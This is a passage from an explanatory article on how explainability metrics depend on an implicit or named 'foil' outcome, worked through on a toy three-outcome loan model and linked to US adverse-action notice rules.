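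Whether a neutral fill is desirable depends on the question. Picard and colleagues want a fill that gives all classes nearly equal scores. In the loan model, the applicant whose only adverse feature is a short history comes closest, with scores of 1, 1.5 and 1. If we used her as the reference case, replacing the declined applicant's short history would change nothing, so a deletion test would treat it as irrelevant. An applicant who wants to know why she was declined rather than approved needs a different reference case.

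Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and a tester can make the network ignore a patch instead of painting over it with a fill. Poolpol and colleagues compared this technique, *attention masking*, with three fills on a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. With a black fill, the deletion area was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random ranking of the patches, so the test barely separated them. With attention masking, the areas were 0.336 and 0.512. Poolpol and colleagues also report that the two best methods swapped ranks depending on the fill, but their confidence intervals overlapped every time, so this is weak evidence that the ranking changed. The model also classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and the results may differ for more accurate models.

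Published scores are difficult to compare. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses a heavily blurred copy of the image as the fill, to keep the altered images more realistic. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* uses noise specific to each image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the average value of each colour channel and deletes the *least* important pixels first, so a large deletion area is good rather than bad. It also uses ROAD, which estimates the missing pixels and adds some noise, without retraining the model.

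Elisha and colleagues used black pixels as the default fill, but also tried Gaussian blur, uniform noise and several others, and report that the trends in their results stayed consistent. This suggests that not every perturbation metric depends heavily on its fill. However, the finding concerns four new metrics for contrasts and groups of classes, not ordinary deletion and insertion, and consistent trends do not necessarily mean that every method kept its rank. A difference between two classes' scores could be steadier than a single score if an unsuitable fill affects both classes in the same way. Testing that would require running both kinds of metric on the same explanations with the same fills.

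## How are counterfactuals and other example-based explanations scored?

A counterfactual explanation supplies its own altered input, so testing it doesn't require choosing fill values. The simplest test is to run the model on that input and check whether it produces the intended outcome. Dembinsky and colleagues list a 2024 review that covers 66 metrics for counterfactuals alone. The common metrics depend, in different ways, on which outcome the counterfactual is supposed to reach.

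### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. They look for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual file, f is the model's output, y′ is the target for that output and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises changing the file. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

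Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating d by adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by the feature's *median absolute deviation*, a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people. A change of €1,000 then adds less to d if the feature varies widely. Minimising this distance also tends to change only a few features. But the deviation is zero for a yes-or-no feature on which most people have the same value, and we can't divide by zero, so for the loan model we can count the changed features instead.

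Let f be the probability of the target outcome and let y′ be 1. With λ = 1, leaving the declined applicant's file unchanged gives the lowest total. With λ = 3 and approval as the target, removing her high debt and short history gives the lowest total, 2.16, compared with 2.99 for changing nothing. With the same λ and referral as the target, removing only her missed payments gives the lowest total. If λ is above about 20 and approval is the target, the lowest total comes from removing all three features, because that raises the probability of approval from 0.77 to 0.94. The search should therefore stop once the outcome has changed.

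The formula needs a target chosen in advance. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), which applies the formula to credit decisions, lists the desired output among the inputs the search needs, along with the model and the applicant's data.

### Validity

*Validity* is the share of counterfactuals for which the model gives the target outcome:

validity = share of cases with f(x′) = y′

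where f now stands for the outcome the model selects. The table shows what each possible change to the applicant's file would do:

| Features removed | Decline score | Referral score | Approval score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| debt | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | decline |
| payments | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | referral |
| history | 5 | 4 | 3 | decline |
| debt, payments | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | referral |
| debt, history | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | approval |
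| payments, history | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | referral |
| all three | 0 | 1 | 4 | approval |

If the foil is "anything but decline", removing the missed payments is a valid counterfactual, and the only valid one with a single change. If the foil is approval, that counterfactual is invalid, and the smallest valid one removes both the debt and the missed payments.

All three kinds of applicant whom the model declines have missed payments, and the model would refer all of them if they had no missed payments. The validity of software that always suggested removing missed payments is therefore undefined until someone specifies the foil. It would be 100% with "anything but decline" as the foil and 0% with approval.

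Some metrics set the target outcome without stating it. For text counterfactuals, *iFlip* (2026) uses the *label flipping rate*, the share of cases in which the predicted label changes to any other label. Counting any change makes no difference if the model has only two outcomes, since there is only one alternative. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, sets a target class for each classification dataset and reduces those with more than two classes to a single pair. This makes the methods comparable, but a lender with three outcomes would have to run the benchmark twice, once for decline and referral and once for decline and approval.

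A valid counterfactual shows that the outcome depends on the features it changes, taken together, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the others. The approval counterfactual doesn't change missed payments, although the model uses them. Wachter and colleagues make the same point with a model that predicted law students' grades. Their method proposed changing the race of black students but not of white students, so an auditor who saw only the white students' counterfactuals could have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use race.

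### Proximity and sparsity

*Proximity* is the distance d(x, x′), and *sparsity* is the number of features that differ between x and x′. Lower values are better for both, which can be confusing given the names. Some researchers report sparsity as the fraction of features that differ.

An unchanged file would get a perfect zero on both metrics but explain nothing, so researchers often score only the valid counterfactuals. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) does this for every metric except validity. Its method changed 29% of the numerical features on average, compared with 89% for the best earlier method. All six of its datasets have two outcomes, so each case had only one possible foil.

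Leaving out the failures can make a weak method look good. Suppose one method tries only single changes, and the foil is approval. It succeeds for the two declined applicants who lack either high debt or a short history, but fails for the one who has all three adverse features. Its validity is 2/3 and its average sparsity is 1. A method that always finds the smallest valid change has a validity of 1, but its average sparsity is 1.33 because the third applicant needs two changes. Comparing the methods only on applicants for whom both succeed would remove the first method's apparent advantage.

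In published results, counterfactuals that stay closer to the original can be valid less often. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) reports an average distance of 1.5 for M-CELS on a standard dataset, against 9.9 for the paper's own method. But M-CELS reached the target in 23% of cases, while the paper's method always did. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), language models produced counterfactuals for their own predictions about people's income. Without an instruction to keep the changes minimal, 97% of the counterfactuals were valid on average. With that instruction, 36% were valid, though the valid ones were closer to the original. Across all the datasets, the models found the smallest valid change about 15% of the time.

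### Plausibility and diversity

A valid counterfactual can still be unrealistic, like some of the altered inputs in deletion tests. Wachter and colleagues note that their search for counterfactuals resembles the search for *adversarial perturbations*, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier give it a completely different label. Such changes seem to work because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real images. *Plausibility* metrics are meant to detect unrealistic counterfactuals.

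Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) use several of these metrics in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*. *Closeness* is the average distance from the counterfactual x′ to its five nearest training cases, whatever their outcomes. The *oracle score* multiplies the probabilities that two separately trained models assign to the target class, so it needs a named target. Furman and colleagues estimate how probable x′ is among the cases that the model assigns to the target class. A counterfactual application could score well on closeness because it resembles many declined applications, yet still be very unusual among approved ones.

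*Diversity* matters when a lender offers several counterfactuals at once. Wachter and colleagues recommend this because the nearest one may rely on something the applicant can't change. A common formula averages the distance between all pairs in a set of k counterfactuals:

diversity = (2 / (k(k − 1))) × Σ d(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ), summed over all pairs

With approval as the foil, the applicant has only two valid counterfactuals, and they differ in one feature. With "anything but decline" as the foil, we could offer her one that removes only missed payments and another that removes debt and history. The resulting files differ in all three features, so the pair gets the highest possible diversity score. But one leads to a reviewer and the other to a loan, so the pair scores higher for mixing answers to two different questions. Liedeker and colleagues use "diversity" for a property of a single counterfactual,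 the degree to which the features it changes are statistically independent.

These goals conflict in practice. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) finds that more diverse counterfactuals are often less plausible, especially when strong relationships between features rule out many combinations. In Furman and colleagues' comparison of methods that explain single cases, CADEX gave the closest counterfactuals and DiCE the sparsest, but both did less well on plausibility than PPCEF and CCHVAE.

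It is also unclear how much these numbers matter to readers. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, heart disease and obesity, and compared the ratings with seven metrics. Over all three datasets, only the *trust score* correlated significantly with overall quality, at a modest 0.31. This metric compares the counterfactual's distance from its predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. Diversity correlated negatively with some ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. With at most 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so it may have missed weaker relationships, but a metric used in place of human judgement should correlate strongly with it.

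### Stability and connectedness

Similar applicants should presumably get similar counterfactuals. El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, measure *stability* with the largest value of

d(x′, z′) / d(x, z)

over inputs z close to x, where z′ is the counterfactual for z. A low value is good.

In the loan model, this value depends on the foil. If the foil is approval, all three kinds of declined applicant have the same nearest approved file, with missed payments and nothing else adverse, so the value is 0, a perfect score. If the foil is referral, each of them only has to remove the missed payments, but their other features still differ, so the value for the applicant with all three problems is 1. The approval counterfactuals score better because the metric compares the files applicants end up with, not the changes they have to make. Yet the advice for reaching approval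 varies from one applicant to another, while the advice for reaching referral is the same for everybody.

*Connectedness* tests whether a counterfactual belongs to a region that contains real cases. A counterfactual is connected to a real case if a chain of small steps links them and the model gives the same outcome at every step. The real case must therefore have the foil outcome, which for a declined applicant is approval. If no such chain links a counterfactual approval to a real approved applicant, the approval may be an accident of how the model fills the gaps in its data.

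El Zini and Awad applied these ideas to text, where earlier work had mostly counted word edits and checked fluency. They compared two methods for rewriting a review so that a sentiment classifier reverses its judgement. MiCE masks and replaces influential words, and POLYJUICE generates a new version with a language model. On 977 restaurant reviews, only about half of each method's counterfactuals were connected under the strictest settings. POLYJUICE was generally more stable, but the comparison may favour it because El Zini and Awad measured distance with a language model's internal representations, which POLYJUICE also uses. The foil was always the opposite sentiment, but if the classifier had included a neutral class, they would have had to choose which class to use as the foil.

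### What is present and what is missing

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrow a distinction from medicine. A patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, and a doctor diagnoses flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are *pertinent positives*, which they define as a minimal set of present features that is enough for the classification. The missing sputum and chills are *pertinent negatives*, a minimal set of features that must be absent for the classification to hold.

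To find a pertinent negative, the method adds features to the input, written δ, and tries to reduce this quantity:

max{s_fact(x + δ) − the highest other score at x + δ, −κ}

This is the margin against whichever other outcome scores highest, and the search gains nothing more once the lead reaches κ. The foil is therefore any other outcome, and the search determines which one. Further terms keep the addition small and realistic. For a handwritten 3, the search found that adding a short line at the top would turn the digit into a 5. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual.

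The declined applicant has no pertinent negatives, because all three features are already present. If the feature were a clean payment record instead of missed payments, its absence would be a pertinent negative, since adding it would lead to referral. The model would be the same, so this kind of explanation depends on which value of a feature counts as absent.

She does have pertinent positives. If we keep some of her features and set the rest to 0, missed payments together with either of the other two are enough for decline to beat both referral and approval. Missed payments alone are enough for decline to beat referral, and any two features are enough for it to beat approval. Dhurandhar and colleagues' method does not distinguish between these cases, but a version with a named foil could.

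### Similar cases and prototypes

A lender could also explain a refusal by showing the applicant a similar person from the training data. This requires a *relevance score*, a formula that measures how closely a training case relates to hers. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that people who can't see why two cases count as similar are unlikely to accept one as an explanation of the other.

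In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) propose minimal tests for scores that rank training cases by relevance. The *identical class test* requires the most relevant training case to have the same class as the prediction. An explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" would fail. For the *identical subclass test*, the researchers randomly merge the original classes into two larger ones and train a model on those. If cats and frogs both become "animal", the best match for a cat should still be a cat. They also apply an older test that compares a trained model with a randomly initialised one. If the ranking of training cases hardly changes, the relevance score barely depends on what the model has learned.

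The tests covered images, text and tables. The best-performing score compared the *gradients of the loss*, the directions in which two cases would push the model's weights during training. It passed the identical class test 99.6% of the time on average and the subclass test 75.3%. Part of its success on the class test comes from how it is calculated, because it includes a comparison of the model's errors that favours cases of the same class. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which uses both tests, notes that with C equally common classes a random choice would pass one time in C.

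The identical class test rules out the cases that a contrastive answer needs. Suppose the lender's training data contain all eight combinations of features. Three differ from the applicant in one feature, and of these, two were declined and one was referred. A declined case can reassure her that the model treats similar people alike. The referred case has the same debt and credit history but no missed payments, so it answers her question about why no reviewer saw her file, but it would fail the test. If she wants to know why the model did not approve her, the nearest approved case has missed payments and nothing else adverse. Contrastive examples therefore need a different test, which checks that the case has the named foil as its outcome rather than the fact.

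A *prototype* is a typical member of a class. In the loan model, the most central declined case has all three adverse features and is the applicant's own file. The most central referred case has high debt and a short history, and for approval we can use the case with no adverse features. The foil determines which prototype to show the applicant. The referral prototype differs from her file only in missed payments, while the approval prototype differs in all three features.

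A simple way to test a set of prototypes is to give each case the outcome of its nearest prototype and count how often this matches the model's outcome. Here six of the eight cases match, and the other two are equally close to the referral and approval prototypes. All eight match if the explanation only has to contrast decline with everything else, but the prototypes fail to explain the two tied cases if it has to contrast referral with approval.

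### Influential training examples

An influential example need not resemble the applicant at all. It matters because the model would treat her differently if it had not learned from that example. The direct way to measure this is *leave-one-out retraining*. As Hanawa and colleagues describe it, we train the model again without example i and compute

influence = loss without i − loss with i

where the loss is −log p and p is the probability of the outcome that the original model predicted. Retraining once for every example is usually too expensive, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*. They can check an estimate by actually removing the example and retraining.

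Influence functions passed Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test only 37% of the time because they kept selecting a few training examples with unusually large gradients, whatever their class. This is a good reason not to present the selected examples to an applicant as similar cases. The estimates of influence may still be correct, since a training example with a different outcome can also affect the model's decision about her.

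The loss has an implicit foil, because it uses the same log probability that mixed referral and approval in an attribution. Suppose retraining without one past applicant raises the declined applicant's approval score from 0 to 1, and retraining without another raises her referral score from 4.5 to 5. By the formula, the second past applicant has about 32 times as much influence as the first. But only the first changes her margin against approval and so helps explain why the model did not approve her.

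## Which metrics need a foil before they can be computed?

Some explainability metrics include an outcome foil in their formulas and cannot be computed until someone specifies it. Others can be computed without one, but the choice of output or replacement values introduces a comparison that the tester may not have noticed. A few involve no alternative to the decision.

| Dependence on a foil | Metrics | What the tester must name, or what the formula already contains |
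|---|---|---|
| Undefined without an outcome foil | Validity for a named target, oracle score, connectedness | The outcome that the counterfactual should reach |
| | Output contrastivity | A second outcome to explain |
| | CAUC, CDROP, CCS | One foil outcome |
| | CGC, CGS | A group of foil outcomes |
| Computable without one, but with a hidden comparison | Deletion, insertion, AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on the class score | A reference case, in the replacement values |
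| | The same metrics, on the probability | A reference case, and every other outcome weighted by its probability |
| | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation, PGI, PGU | Altered copies of the input, and the other outcomes if the score is a probability |
| | CDS, PGS | A reference case, and every outcome outside the fact or its group |
| | Label flipping rate | "Anything but the fact" |
| | Influence measured by the loss | Every other outcome, weighted by its probability |
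| Independent of any foil | Size of the explanation, stability under noise, model randomisation | Nothing |

If a model has only two outcomes, the outcome foil can only be the other outcome, so metrics in the first group cause no difficulty. The tester still has to choose a reference case.

### What the foil-independent metrics can show

The metrics in the last group test whether an explanation is compact, whether it is steady, and whether it depends on the model. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, measure size with the *entropy* of the attribution:

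complexity = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

where qᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution. The value is 0 if one feature has all of it and highest if every feature has the same amount, so low is good. To measure stability, they add slight random noise to an image, explain the decision again and compare the two heat maps. They use *structural similarity* (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images, so high is good.

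*Model randomisation*, which Hanawa and colleagues applied to similar cases, checks whether an explanation changes when random weights replace the learned ones. Failure is a serious problem, but a pass shows little about whether the explanation addresses a contrast. Williamson and colleagues point out that the test compares explanations between models, while an explanation may also need to vary between classes within one model.

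We could apply these metrics to three attributions for the declined applicant. In the order high debt, missed payments and short history, they are (3, 2, 1) for the decline score, (0, 2, 0.5) for the margin against referral and (3.5, 2.5, 4) for the margin against approval. All three consist of the model's weights, so they stay the same for a slightly altered applicant and get a perfect stability score. All three would change if we randomised the weights. Only entropy distinguishes them, at 1.01, 0.50 and 1.08. The attribution for referral is the most compact, but that doesn't make it a good answer to the question of why the model did not approve her.

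Arrighi and colleagues tested Grad-CAM alongside Eigen-CAM, a method that draws a heat map from the strongest pattern in the network's internal activations. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class scores, so it gives the same map for every class and can't explain why the model chose one over another. Yet on photographs from 50 ImageNet categories, with a conventionally trained network, it beat Grad-CAM on both stability (0.61 against 0.38) and complexity (9.66 against 10.20, where lower is better).

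### Comparing the explanations for two outcomes

*Output contrastivity* measures how similar two explanations of the same case are, one for the predicted outcome and one for another outcome. Low similarity is good. Eigen-CAM would score badly because it gives the same explanation for every outcome. Dembinsky and colleagues found versions that compare the most likely class with the least likely one, a random one, or the only other class in a two-class task. The versions also measure similarity in different ways, including distance, rank correlation and SSIM.

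These choices change the result for the loan model. The contributions to the three class scores are (3, 2, 1) for decline, (3, 0, 0.5) for referral and (−0.5, −0.5, −3) for approval. The straight-line distance from the decline attribution is 5.9 for approval, the least likely outcome, but only 2.1 for referral. Choosing the class at random could produce either number. By rank correlation, however, the approval attribution is more similar to the decline attribution (0.87) than the referral attribution is (0.5), because the short history ranks last for both decline and approval, even though it is the weakest support for decline and the strongest evidence against approval.

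Output contrastivity also doesn't test whether the two explanations should differ. Dembinsky and colleagues class it as a test of plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) rather than faithfulness. An explanation tool that picked different features at random for each class could do well on it. High debt adds 3 points to both the decline and referral scores, so accurate explanations of both must include it, and this overlap lowers their output contrastivity.

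*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) proposes the better condition that explanations for two outputs should differ if the features contributing to them differ. To test this, the paper uses optimisation to create an image patch that affects one class's output but not another's. The patch should get some credit in the explanation for the first class and none in the explanation for the second. In the loan model, missed payments already behave like this patch, because they raise the decline score and have no effect on the referral score. A correct attribution for referral therefore gives them 0.

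A version for language models, in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025), uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) and Q(i) are the importance of word i for two classes, such as positive and negative sentiment, and a high divergence between P and Q is considered good. When there are only two classes, their probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. A gradient explanation of the first probability is therefore exactly the negative of an explanation of the second. If we drop the signs to turn them into distributions, P and Q are identical and the divergence is 0, the worst possible score, even though both explanations are correct. With more classes, the divergence also depends on the order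 of comparison. Comparing the applicant's decline attribution with her referral attribution gives an infinite divergence, because missed payments have no importance for referral, while the opposite order gives 0.44.

Arrighi and colleagues use a random class and SSIM. They mainly study *supervised contrastive learning*, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. (Despite its name, it is unrelated to contrastive explanation.) On the 50-category dataset, Grad-CAM's maps were more stable for networks trained this way than for conventional ones (0.61 against 0.38). They were also more compact and did better in a deletion test. But the similarity between maps for different classes rose from 0.20 to 0.34, which is worse. An auditor who looked only at stability and size would have missed this. The networks also differed in accuracy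 (86% against 89%), so the training method may not be the only cause.

Contrastivity also depends on technical settings. On the DenseNet network, all six methods passed Williamson and colleagues' test for differences between classes when the maps came from the last convolutional layer. Only two passed when the maps came from a later layer, although the model and classes were the same.

### Deleting evidence while watching two outcomes

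A more direct approach is to delete the features that an explanation names and watch what happens to both the fact and the foil. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, do this with a quantity that is high when the fact is probable and the foil is not:

contrastive score = p_A × (1 − p_B)

p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the fact and the foil. *CAUC*, or contrastive area under the curve, is the area under the curve of this score as we delete pixels in the order of the heat map. A low value is good, because deleting the evidence for A over B should make the score fall quickly. *CDROP*, the contrastive drop, also adjusts for how sparse the map is, and a high value is good.

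In one example, a network assigned a photograph probabilities of 0.839 for "cello" and 0.021 for "violin". An ordinary Grad-CAM map for "cello" marked about 12,400 pixels and scored 0.033 on CAUC and 0.309 on CDROP. The contrastive map marked about 2,400 pixels, mainly at the bottom of the instrument's body, and scored 0.023 on CAUC and 0.505 on CDROP.

Researchers can also test a contrastive method with a metric that leaves out the foil. In *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that a heat map might identify income as the main reason for a loan refusal without showing what separates refusal from approval. Their method alters an image to lower the fact's class score and raise the foil's, while keeping the other scores steady. Among other metrics, they tested it with the *class deviation score* (CDS), where higher is better. According to Elisha and colleagues,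 CDS measures how the prediction shifts after masking but evaluates only the target class. It could therefore reward a map for lowering the fact's probability even if the foil's probability fell too.

Elisha and colleagues propose four metrics. To compute each one, they delete the top-ranked pixels by painting them black, in steps of 10% from 10% to 90% of the image, and take the area under the resulting curve. Let x_α be the image after deleting a fraction α of its pixels, and let drop_k = p_k(x) − p_k(x_α) be the fall in the probability of class k. Higher values are better for all four metrics.

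| Metric | Example question | Evidence deleted | Quantity under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive contrastivity score (CCS) | Why sports car and not convertible? | For the foil B over the fact A | p_A(x_α) − p_B(x_α) |
| Class group contrastivity (CGC) | Why sports car and not other cars? | For A over the rest of its group | ½ (drop_A − average drop in the rest) |
| Pointwise group score (PGS) | Why car? | For the whole group | Average drop in the group |
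| Contrastive group score (CGS) | Why car and not truck? | For one group over another | ½ (average drop in the first group − average drop in the second) |

The direction of CCS is easy to get wrong. CCS deletes the evidence for the foil, while the other two contrastive metrics delete evidence for the fact. If the map is good, the fact should then score well above the foil under CCS. The appendix to Elisha and colleagues' paper illustrates contrastive maps with one built from s_A − s_B, which shows the evidence for A over B, so anyone calculating CCS as defined has to swap the classes.

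Suppose we apply CCS to the declined applicant with referral as the foil. Her contributions to referral over decline are 0 for high debt, −2 for missed payments and −0.5 for the short history, so the correct order of deletion is debt, history, payments. Averaging the gap between the two probabilities after one deletion and after two gives 0.35, the best result of the six possible orders. The map for decline over referral is also correct, but using it here by mistake reverses the order to payments, history, debt and gives −0.28, the worst result of the six.

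If the foil group contains every other outcome, CGC ranks maps just as a single-class metric would. For the question "Why decline rather than anything else?", the group consists of referral and approval. The three probabilities add up to 1, so any fall in the probability of decline equals the total rise in the other two. CGC then equals exactly three quarters of the average fall in the probability of decline, so the single-class metric already measures the contrast between decline and all other outcomes.

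### Three reasons, three winners

The simplest way to test what scores highly under these formulas is to remove the applicant's features one at a time. Each row of the table shows how much a different quantity falls.

| Quantity | Remove high debt | Remove missed payments | Remove short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline score | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of decline | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Margin against referral | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
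| Margin against approval | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| p(decline) − p(approval) | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| p(decline) × (1 − p(approval)) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The decline score ranks high debt first, the probability of decline ranks missed payments first, and the margin against approval ranks the short history first. An explanation scores best on the measure that matches the question it answers. The probability of decline agrees with the margin against referral because referral makes up almost all of the probability's hidden foil.

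The last two rows are more worrying. Both use approval as the foil, one with subtraction, as in CCS, and the other with multiplication, as in CAUC. Yet both rank missed payments first, which is the correct ranking for referral. Approval starts with a probability of only 0.002, so most of the change in either formula comes from the fall in the probability of decline, and most of that lost probability goes to referral. Elisha and colleagues criticise CAUC's multiplication for handling improbable foils badly and recommend subtraction instead, but subtraction has the same problem here.

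They prefer probabilities to class scores because probabilities have fixed limits and are easier to interpret. We can keep that advantage and still exclude the third outcome by using the fact's share of the pair's combined probability:

p_A / (p_A + p_B)

This share depends only on the margin between A and B. With approval as the foil, the share falls by 0.07 when we remove high debt, 0.03 when we remove missed payments and 0.12 when we remove the short history, so the short history ranks first again. A contrastive metric needs both a named foil and a formula that other outcomes don't affect.

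### A reversal on photographs

Elisha and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on four image classifiers and three datasets. They tested five methods on the two convolutional networks and five on the two vision transformers, including Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) on both. The fact was the model's top class, and the foil was automatically set to the next most probable class in the same semantic group. They took the groups from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and each group contained at least five classes.

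The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Arrows show whether a high or low value is good.

| Method | Deletion ↓ | CAUC (×10⁻³) ↓ | CDROP (×10⁻²) ↑ | CDS ↑ | CCS ↑ | PGS ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.41 | 3.16 | 7.85 | 6.24 | 25.07 | 46.17 |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 | 3.22 | 8.40 | 6.11 | 22.10 | 41.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 3.29 | 8.15 | 6.02 | 22.64 | 42.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.45 | 3.35 | 7.54 | 5.95 | 13.48 | 27.64 |
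| SHAP | 20.29 | 3.46 | 5.63 | 5.59 | 15.91 | 33.16 |

Integrated Gradients scores better than SHAP on deletion (18.45 vs. 20.29, lower is better) but worse on CCS (13.48 vs. 15.91, higher is better). The same reversal appears on the other convolutional network and on the other two datasets, so which of the two methods looks better depends on the metric.

The experiment doesn't establish that SHAP explains contrasts better and Integrated Gradients explains single classes better, because the explanations changed along with the metrics. Elisha and colleagues adapted the maps to each metric, using a contrastive version of SHAP for CCS, for example, and a group version for PGS. The presence of a foil also can't explain the results by itself, since SHAP wins on PGS, which has no named foil, while CAUC and CDROP, which do have one, agree with deletion. A cleaner experiment would score one fixed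 set of maps with both kinds of metric, then repeat the comparison with maps made for the foil.

Another reason for caution is that IIA came first on all four new metrics, and three of the four people who proposed those metrics had also helped develop IIA. That doesn't make the results wrong, but when IIA came only third on CDROP, Elisha and colleagues took this as a sign that CDROP may be missing something, partly because they already considered IIA the better method. Someone who doubted IIA could use the same result to question CCS.

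They also infer from the higher values of PGS and CGS that groups are easier to explain than individual classes. But the metrics are not on a common scale, so their values are useful for ranking methods on one metric but can't be compared across metrics. The other metrics measure changes, while CCS measures the gap that remains after deletion, so it can be high simply because the model was confident to begin with. And since a group's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the average fall across five or more classes can't exceed 0.2, or 20 percentage points. A PGS of 46 therefore can't be an average fall in percentage points.

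### Could a complete explanation do without a foil?

Someone might object that the lender could avoid choosing a foil in advance by explaining every class score. The applicant's full explanation would contain nine contributions, three for each outcome, and subtracting one outcome's contributions from another's would explain the margin between them. Jacovi and colleagues note that in a typical classifier's last layer, the scores of the fact and the foil don't depend on the weights of any other class. The contributions for those two outcomes would therefore be enough to answer each question.

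This objection is correct for outcome foils if the attribution method allows the subtraction. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values allow it if we use the same reference case throughout. Standard Grad-CAM does not, because it replaces negative values with zero. All three of the applicant's contributions to approval are negative, so a method that replaced negative values with zero would report (0, 0, 0). Subtracting this from the decline attribution leaves (3, 2, 1), which ranks high debt first, but the correct answer for approval is the short history. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 causes a similar problem because the maps no longer share a unit.

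The nine numbers also depend on a reference case, which here is an applicant with no adverse features. To explain why the model treated the woman differently from a neighbour who has also missed payments, we would have to recalculate them with the neighbour as the reference.

Most explanations that people receive are short lists of reasons, which leave out the information that the objection relies on. Suppose the lender reports only the largest contribution to each class score. It reports high debt for both decline and referral, and for approval it reports that her short history counted against her. These statements are all true and cover every outcome, but they omit missed payments, the main reason the model declined her instead of referring her to a reviewer. She couldn't work that reason out from the list.

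A complete explanation would not give an auditor a single score either. The lender's model has two possible foils for each decision, so the auditor could calculate a contrastive metric for both and report two numbers. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so each photograph has 999 possible foils. Averaging over them would give the class that nearly won the same weight as each of the hundreds that nobody would have considered.

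## Which foil does the law point to in a high-risk decision?

A lending decision has far fewer possible outcome foils than a photograph classification, and for some decisions the law narrows the choice further. American credit law implies that the foil is approval and describes two acceptable reference cases. European law gives people a right to an explanation but leaves most of the comparison unspecified.

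### Principal reasons

American lenders must give the "principal reasons" when they take adverse action against a customer. This duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. Lenders call this letter an *adverse action notice*. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) lists three kinds of adverse action: refusing credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested, ending an account or worsening its terms, and refusing to raise a credit limit.

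In each case the outcome foil is what the customer asked for or already had, which for the declined applicant is approval. A referral would not have given her any credit, so the notice doesn't have to explain why no reviewer saw her file.

An explanation must do more than name the foil. Under the regulation, as quoted in *reg b adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum, it is insufficient to tell an applicant that she failed to achieve a qualifying score. This tells her that she was declined rather than approved, which she already knew, but not why.

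The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". This is a legal version of faithfulness. A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The comment's example is the age of the applicant's car. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

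The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. Its notice can list "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The notice can therefore name a feature without stating the applicant's value for that feature or the value that would have been better.

The notice also has to explain the right fact, which is the refusal rather than the credit score. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. According to the CFPB, disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy the duty to explain the refusal. For example, a short credit history might be the main reason for a low score, while the lender refused the loan because of missed payments.

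If a scoring system neither approves nor declines an application and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages. Suppose a loan model refers an applicant with high debt and a short credit history to a reviewer, who declines her. The model didn't decline her, so its part of the explanation presumably has to cover why it referred her rather than approving her.

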